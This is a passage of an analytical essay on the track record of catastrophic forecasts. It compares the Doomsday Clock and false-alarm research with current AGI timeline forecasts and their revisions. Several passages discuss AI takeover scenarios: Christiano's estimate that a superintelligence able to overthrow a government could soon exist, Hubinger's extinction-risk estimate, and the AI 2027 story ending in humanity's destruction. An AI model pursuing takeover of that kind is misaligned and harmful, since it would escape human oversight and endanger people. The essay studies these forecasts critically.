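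Some of the editors' statements predicted much more than others. After the Soviet test in 1949, they told Americans not to expect bombs to fall within a month or a year, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. But in 1953, after both sides had tested hydrogen devices, they wrote that after only a few more swings of the pendulum, "from Moscow to Chicago, atomic explosions will strike midnight for Western civilization". They gave no date, but no reasonable reader would have taken a few swings to mean more than seventy years, so the forecast was wrong.

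In 1960 Rabinowitch moved the hands of the Doomsday Clock back to seven minutes to midnight. The superpowers had avoided a direct clash over the 1956 Suez crisis, and their scientists were meeting at the new Pugwash conferences. He seems to have suffered no consequences for the 1953 warning, and he didn't have to admit a mistake, because he could move the hands and say that the world had changed.

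Rabinowitch explained that he didn't mean the clock to follow the "ups and downs of the international power struggle", only basic changes in the level of danger. This helps to explain why it stood at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis. Wellerstein also gives a simpler reason, that the crisis ended before Rabinowitch could change the cover. The psychologist Steven Pinker has complained that the clock put the world further from midnight in 1962 than in the much calmer year of 2007. If the clock measures danger at a given moment, he is right and the clock was badly wrong.

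### Whether the clock is a forecast

In answers to common questions that Transcend reprinted, the *Bulletin*'s staff say the Doomsday Clock is "not a forecasting tool" and compare themselves to a doctor making a diagnosis. But a doctor who diagnoses a serious illness is also telling the patient what will probably happen without treatment, and the *Bulletin*'s board has made claims of the same kind. In 2015 and 2016 it called the probability of global catastrophe "very high". In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (January 2026), the board recalled its warning that any delay in changing course made a catastrophe more likely.

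These are forecasts with the numbers and dates left out. Nobody can test them, and a quiet year can never count against the clock.

Critics say this makes it useless. Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, compares it to a risk scale of 1 to 100 that never drops below 99. The comparison is about right if the clock covers a whole day, since even the 1991 setting of 17 minutes to midnight is only 1.2 percent of 24 hours. Ball thinks a constant red alert is not really an alert. He also says that the *Bulletin* has no published method and that a warning of 90 seconds suggests it is too late to do anything.

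Ball's charge fits the recent clock much better than the old one. Up to 1991 the *Bulletin* moved the hands forward seven times and back seven times, so a reader could learn something from each move. Since then it has moved them forward twelve times and back once. The moves have also become much smaller as the hands have neared midnight. The *Bulletin* moved them by four minutes in response to the first Soviet test, but by only ten seconds in response to the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

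It has also become harder to tell what the clock is about. The Atlantic Council's survey of geopolitical experts in late 2025 found that far fewer expected nuclear weapons to be used than had a year earlier. In January 2026 the board moved the clock four seconds closer to midnight. The two are consistent because the board also counts climate change, biological threats and AI, but a reader can't tell from the clock which of these dangers has grown.

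Some of the clock's supporters share the worry. Joseph Cirincione, who has worked on nuclear policy for decades, told 404 Media that being so close to midnight may make the clock less powerful (*The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?*, 2026). He still wants to keep it, because no other symbol of nuclear danger has caught on. Fortune (2023) reports that Lawrence Krauss, who led the clock's scientists from 2009 to 2018, calls it a successful "publicity stunt".

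Alexandra Bell, who runs the *Bulletin*, replies that a plain statement by scientists would never reach as many people, and that traffic to its website is up. Simon Beard, who researches existential risk at Cambridge, defended the late setting to Kelvey. He said the clock is set by comparing what governments are doing with what they need to do, so it can be closer to midnight than it was in the Cold War even if the world is no more dangerous. That meaning is coherent, but few people who see the headline will guess it.

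Bell has a good case if the aim of the Doomsday Clock is to get attention. Newspapers still report every move, though nearly eighty years have passed without the catastrophe that midnight stands for. There is much less evidence that the attention has any effect. Wellerstein thinks the clock gets articles written but has never produced radical change.

### What researchers have measured

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the false-alarm effect. In the experiments he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), he told volunteers to expect an electric shock, canceled it, and then threatened them again. Their bodies reacted less to the second threat, by measures such as heart rate. This shows that a canceled threat makes the next one less frightening, but not that people would fail to protect themselves, because the volunteers could only wait.

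Tornado warnings are better evidence about behavior. About three in four American warnings are false alarms, and the rate varies from place to place. In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from more than 20,000 tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. They inferred this effect from casualties and didn't observe what people did when the sirens went off.

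Surveys have produced mixed results. Joseph Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people for a 2015 study and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for a 2019 study and found no such link. In both studies, people had little idea how many false alarms their county had had. Most of Lim's respondents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

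Studies of hurricanes also suggest that people largely forgive false alarms. In 1996, two hurricanes led to evacuation orders in South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. When Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter questioned South Carolina residents afterward, few gave the first false alarm as a reason for staying home the second time.

In a laboratory task that Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn reported in 2015, volunteers decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. They trusted the advice less when it had often been wrong, but slightly reducing false alarms made little difference. Telling them the probability of frost helped more.

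The false-alarm effect therefore seems to be real but modest, and easy to miss outside the laboratory.

### Confident advisers who turn out wrong

Other experiments have separated the effect of being wrong from the effect of having been confident. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge two witnesses in a mock trial. One was sure of everything, and the other admitted being unsure of a minor detail. At first people believed the sure witness more, but after learning that both had got the minor detail wrong, they believed the witness who had admitted doubt more.

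Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun (2013) found the same penalty for confident advisers, as long as people could see how accurate the advice had been. When people had to pay to find out, or couldn't find out at all, confident advisers kept their influence whether they were right or wrong. People were also less willing to pay to see a confident adviser's record.

In experiments that Tenney and another group of colleagues published in 2019, people turned against advisers who had expressed their overconfidence in words, but not against those who had shown it only through their manner, probably because advisers can later deny what their manner implied. The Doomsday Clock has some of the same advantage, because few people could say what "85 seconds to midnight" means, and so few could say that it was false.

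### Dated forecasts of climate catastrophe

The research closest to the atomic scientists' case is *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), by David Rode and Paul Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University. They collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970 and found that all 48 whose deadlines had passed by the end of 2020 were wrong. Many of the forecasters had never admitted any uncertainty about the date.

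The score of 0 out of 48 is less damning than it sounds, because it was partly guaranteed. If a truly apocalyptic forecast had come true, nobody would have been collecting predictions, so people can only observe such forecasts when they fail, as Rode himself says.

Rode thinks a string of such failures can undermine trust in the science behind them (Labroots, 2021). He may well be right, but in *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) measured how visible the forecasts were online rather than how much people trusted the science. They found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty were less visible, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. The public therefore hears most about the forecasts that are most likely to fail embarrassingly, and scientists may get the blame for predictions that other people made.

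One forecaster Rode singles out is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. In 1990 Ehrlich lost a well-known bet about metal prices, but he also won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honors in ecology. His fellow scientists evidently didn't hold the forecasts against him, though skeptics have quoted them ever since.

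### What carries over to rare disasters

People who live with tornado warnings hear several a year, and an occasional tornado restores their trust. Warnings of nuclear war have had no such confirmation. Even at a steady risk of 1 percent a year, the years since 1945 could easily have passed without a nuclear war. If that was the true risk, a scientist who announced it every ten years would have been right each time but would seem to have raised eight false alarms.

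The size of the effect on tornado casualties can't be applied to nuclear warnings either. A person decides alone and within minutes to ignore a siren, but a government decides about arms control over years, while weighing many other things. Some of the psychology probably does apply. If people don't know how often their own county's tornado warnings fail, they are even less likely to remember what a physicist said about nuclear war ten years earlier.

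Mueller's list of failed nuclear warnings suggests that they did little harm to the people who gave them, because similar warnings kept being made and believed. In 1964 a high-level American committee declared that the spread of nuclear weapons was nearing a point of no return. More than four decades later, a think tank reported something close to a consensus among experts that the world was "on the verge of a new nuclear age". Mueller calls the old fear "continuously discredited", but shows that officials went on believing in it.

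### The features that cost most

A failed warning seems to damage a scientist's reputation most when it is specific enough to check. Sagan's forecast about Kuwait was the only one of these warnings that did its author lasting damage, and anyone could check it within a year because he had specified the fires, the region and the harm. He had said only that the smoke might cause this harm, which was more cautious than many warnings that did their authors no damage, but his critics left out the "might". Pauling's estimate of 16 million deaths was probably much further from the truth, but no event could show that it was wrong.

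Setting a date matters less by itself. Snow's ten-year deadline passed in 1970, and by then he had become a government minister and a member of the House of Lords. A deadline is a risk to the forecaster mainly when it is short enough for people to remember the forecast, or when an opponent writes it down.

People listen more to confident advisers and check them less, so a forecaster who wants attention now has a reason to sound sure. If the forecast is wrong, that confidence makes the error more damaging, but only once someone finds it, and the damage often falls on colleagues who were more careful.

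The *Bulletin* was too vague to be proved wrong, but its vagueness also drew criticism. Ball could not accuse the clock of a wrong forecast, so he faulted it for being uninformative.

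## What the record suggests for people who forecast AI risk

Gordin wrote about the Soviet bomb forecasts partly for today's forecasters, including those who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term roughly means an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions vary. He calls the history "not an encouraging precedent". Americans in 1945 were predicting when one rival would build one technology, which they had already built themselves, and most of them still got the date wrong. He thinks forecasting AGI is much harder.

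His one success story is from 1964, when American officials announced China's first nuclear test a few weeks before it took place. They already had satellite photographs of the test site, so they were hardly forecasting in the way Groves or Szilard had.

Ord, who also studied the bomb for the sake of later technologies, recommended reading its history as a traveler's account of a nearby country, not as a map. In 2022 he hoped AI would avoid an arms race, because AI isn't a weapon and companies would do more of the work than governments.

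### Where the two cases are alike

Governments kept many of the relevant facts secret in the 1940s, and AI companies do so now. Outsiders judge AI progress mostly from products and public tests, which lag behind what the companies have. According to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, Anthropic was using its Mythos Preview model internally six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

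Forecasters also use "AGI" to mean different things. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg expected an AI by 2028 that could handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which could also do exceptional things such as develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. But Hassabis means something close to Legg's full AGI. He has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. The two men's forecasts for this harder milestone are probably several years apart, even though both can seem to predict "AGI by about 2028".

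Gordin warned that agreement on "five years" reassured people who had reached the number by different arguments. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI would automate programming, based on the length of tasks AI can do, how much it speeds up programmers, and company revenue. The dates were close together, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the project, became slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent, because the same few people chose the numbers that went into all three, and they admitted that they might have unconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views.

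Forecasters may also copy one another. The essay *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* describes the people who predict AGI soon as an insular group "saying increasingly small numbers to each other". Some evidence supports this. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) finds that forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. They could all have been responding to the same news, but Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, has said that in mid-2024 he moved his own date earlier at least partly because he was spending time around people with earlier dates.

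Many AI warnings are conditional, as the atomic scientists' were. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports a forecast by Christiano, a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board. Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also wants companies to pause work on better algorithms. If they do, that would be a slowdown, and nobody will be able to test his forecast.

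Two days later the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, had already changed the wording, summarizing the forecast as "potential takeover by AIs within 6-12 months". An AI that could overthrow a government may not do it, just as a country with enough bombs to destroy its enemy's cities may not use them. How Christiano's critics judge the forecast in November 2027 will depend heavily on whether they remember it as being about the ability to take over or about a takeover itself.

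### Where they differ

The atomic bomb existed in 1945, and everyone could recognize another one. When the Soviets tested theirs, American aircraft collected radioactive dust, which settled within weeks whether the Soviets had the bomb. AGI may arrive gradually, and people may disagree about whether it is already here or still years away.

People forecasting when the Soviet Union would build a bomb could also start from how long the American one had taken. Nobody has built AGI, so its forecasters extend trends instead, and have to guess what level on those trends would amount to AGI.

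Another difference is that insiders have recently forecast AI well, whereas Groves, who knew more secrets than anyone, made the worst forecast of the Soviet bomb. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had predicted the slowest progress, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had mostly predicted slightly too much progress. Todd suggests that when a leader predicted something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

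The likely reason is that Groves knew little about the rival project he was forecasting, whereas company leaders are forecasting their own. They also have a financial interest in sounding optimistic about progress, much as the Air Force had an interest in predicting an early Soviet bomb. That is a reason to check their record, but it doesn't make their forecasts wrong. It is harder to attribute self-interest to employees who say that their employer's product might kill everyone, since such warnings can end their careers. Critics sometimes answer that these warnings advertise the product's power.

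### What would settle three current forecasts

In November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at better than even, with 65 percent as his provisional figure, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The deadline is clear, but the forecast also needs a test for minimal AGI. A fair test would give independent testers a few months to look for mental tasks that most adults can do and the system can't. The forecast event will have happened if they find almost none by the end of 2027, but not if they easily find many. People will dispute the result if the system can draft a contract but can't be trusted with an errand that takes a week.

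Even a clear result would be weak evidence about Legg's judgment. If minimal AGI arrives in time, that would favor his 65 percent estimate over his earlier 50 percent by a factor of 1.3, and if it doesn't, that would favor the earlier estimate by about 1.4.

The most carefully specified forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from that April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as paying people to do the work. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so it is clear in advance who will judge the forecast.

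The median expert's date for this was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which each group thought 80 percent likely. If we treat the experts' answers as one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

and it reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s. A newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would be making the forecast sound several years earlier than it is.

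Again assuming that AGI comes this century, the experts gave a 25 percent chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 25 percent chance that it arrives after 2065. The forecast would count as right if AGI arrived between those years, and badly wrong if it arrived in 2030. The panel also made a nearer forecast that can be checked sooner. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI could complete programming tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. While the survey was still open, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. The panel clearly underestimated near-term progress, which is some reason to think that its 2050 forecast for AGI is also too late.

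Evan Hubinger's estimate is the hardest to score. In September 2026 Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade, according to CBS News (*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026) and other outlets. He thought the risk from current models was low. Leanne Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) attaches the condition that there are no proper safeguards, but its headline omits that condition and changes "could kill" to "killing".

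Nobody would be left to confirm Hubinger's forecast if everyone died, and survival to September 2036 would be only weak evidence against it. Hubinger gave survival at most a 90 percent chance, while someone who put the risk at 1 percent would have given it 99 percent. Ten years of survival would therefore favor the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.1. Spread evenly, a 10 percent risk over a decade is about 1 percent a year. That matches Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, which 81 years without such a war have not ruled out.

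| Forecast | Right if | Wrong if | Not testable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg: minimal AGI before 2028, 65% | By the end of 2027, testers find almost no ordinary mental tasks it fails | They easily find many | Nobody agrees on a test |
| Expert panel: AGI in 2050, if it comes this century | Most panelists agree it arrived between 2039 and 2065 | They agree it arrived well outside those years | It doesn't arrive before 2100 |
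| Hubinger: above 10% risk of extinction within a decade | No single outcome can show this | No single outcome can show this | Safeguards turn out to be part of the condition, and companies adopt them |

Forecasters can make a warning like Hubinger's more useful by adding earlier events that they expect to see if they are right. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about whether AI will set off an explosion of progress before 2029 that leaves it more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is above 50 percent, and Erdil thinks it is about 20 percent. They also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects AIs that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. By January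 2028, people will be able to check these predictions and will know much more about which forecaster to believe.

### How the AI 2027 authors changed their dates

The AI forecast most like *One World or None* in its reach is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the next few years in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. In one ending the developers slow down, and in the other they race on and humanity is destroyed. Eli Lifland, a coauthor, told AXRP in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the authors had seen no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way to the end. They said they aimed to be accurate, not to advocate. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it.

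AI 2027 caused confusion with its title, because 2027 was its authors' mode (the single most likely year) and their medians were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and the rest later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30 percent, and the total doesn't pass 50 percent until 2029.

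In January 2026 newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had backed down. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had rolled back his timeline for "AI doom", and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) gave the new date as 2030. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that several articles had implied it was once confident about 2027, and that some had made the change look bigger by comparing the old mode with a new median. It also admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

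The newspapers were right that the dates had moved. The table shows the two men's median dates for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Some of the early figures are reconstructed from what the men said at the time.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
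| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Three months after the stories about a delay, both men moved their dates about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. A new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of what full automation of programming would require. He had thought AI would need to manage tasks that take a person three years, and now he thought one year would be enough. This estimate was a judgment that no measurement could have settled.

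The record doesn't fit the "five years away" pattern well, though critics may see another case of it. Between December 2022 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's expected wait shrank from about four and a half years to a little over three. It shrank by less than the time that passed, but the CIA's expected wait for a Soviet bomb hardly shrank at all between 1946 and 1948. Lifland's expected wait fell from about 39 years in 2021 to about seven.

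The AI Futures Project has also graded the scenario. By mid-2026 it judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. The scenario had predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by then, which apparently hadn't happened. Its biggest error was to overestimate how much the public would care about AI, at least on the survey chosen as a measure. It underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

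The authors assigned these grades themselves, but that is still more than the atomic scientists did. Rabinowitch could move the hands of the Doomsday Clock without saying which forecast had failed. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their old numbers beside their new ones, which made it easy for journalists to report a retreat but also lets anyone check what changed.

Since mid-2026 the group has assumed in its forecasts that AI will advance as fast as is technically feasible, but it is also campaigning for a slowdown. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more of them. If governments agree, the forecasts can't be tested, and the group will be able to say that its warning worked. It could guard against that temptation by publishing a second set of dates now for a world with a slowdown.

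### Whether the alarms have cost trust

People who think AI safety advocates have raised false alarms often cite GPT-2 first. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

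OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks mistaken as a claim about that model. OpenAI was less certain than the jokes suggest. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. The broader worry was sound, because people now use much better models for spam and impersonation. But the warning about GPT-2, like Sagan's forecast about Kuwait, was specific enough for everyone to check within a year.

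Skeptics can also point to predictions with dates. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website from the AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as failures. The one success was the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and none of the four failures was a warning of catastrophe. But the men who made them have all warned about AI's dangers too, so listeners may not distinguish between the two kinds of prediction.

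Todd has the better evidence about capabilities, since he compares whole groups of forecasters on the same questions. He is not neutral, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also reports his own misses. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

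The people who said AI would soon be very capable have mostly been right, and some of them also say it may be catastrophic. Their record helps their case, because an AI would have to be very capable to overthrow a government, but it doesn't show that such an AI would try or that nobody could stop it. Similarly, the atomic scientists were right about the Soviet bomb, but Einstein's forecast about war was still wrong.

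AI forecasters who missed a date still get attention. Six months after newspapers reported Kokotajlo's delay, Axios previewed his group's next proposal, and Hubinger's estimate made international news that September. But press coverage doesn't show whether people trust them. Researchers could test this by telling some people about a forecaster's missed dates, telling others nothing, and asking both groups how much they believe the forecaster's next warning.

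The public's view of how important AI will be has not changed much. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public, superforecasters and experts to rate AI's importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. Over those nine months the public's average rose from 7.18 to 7.25, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.
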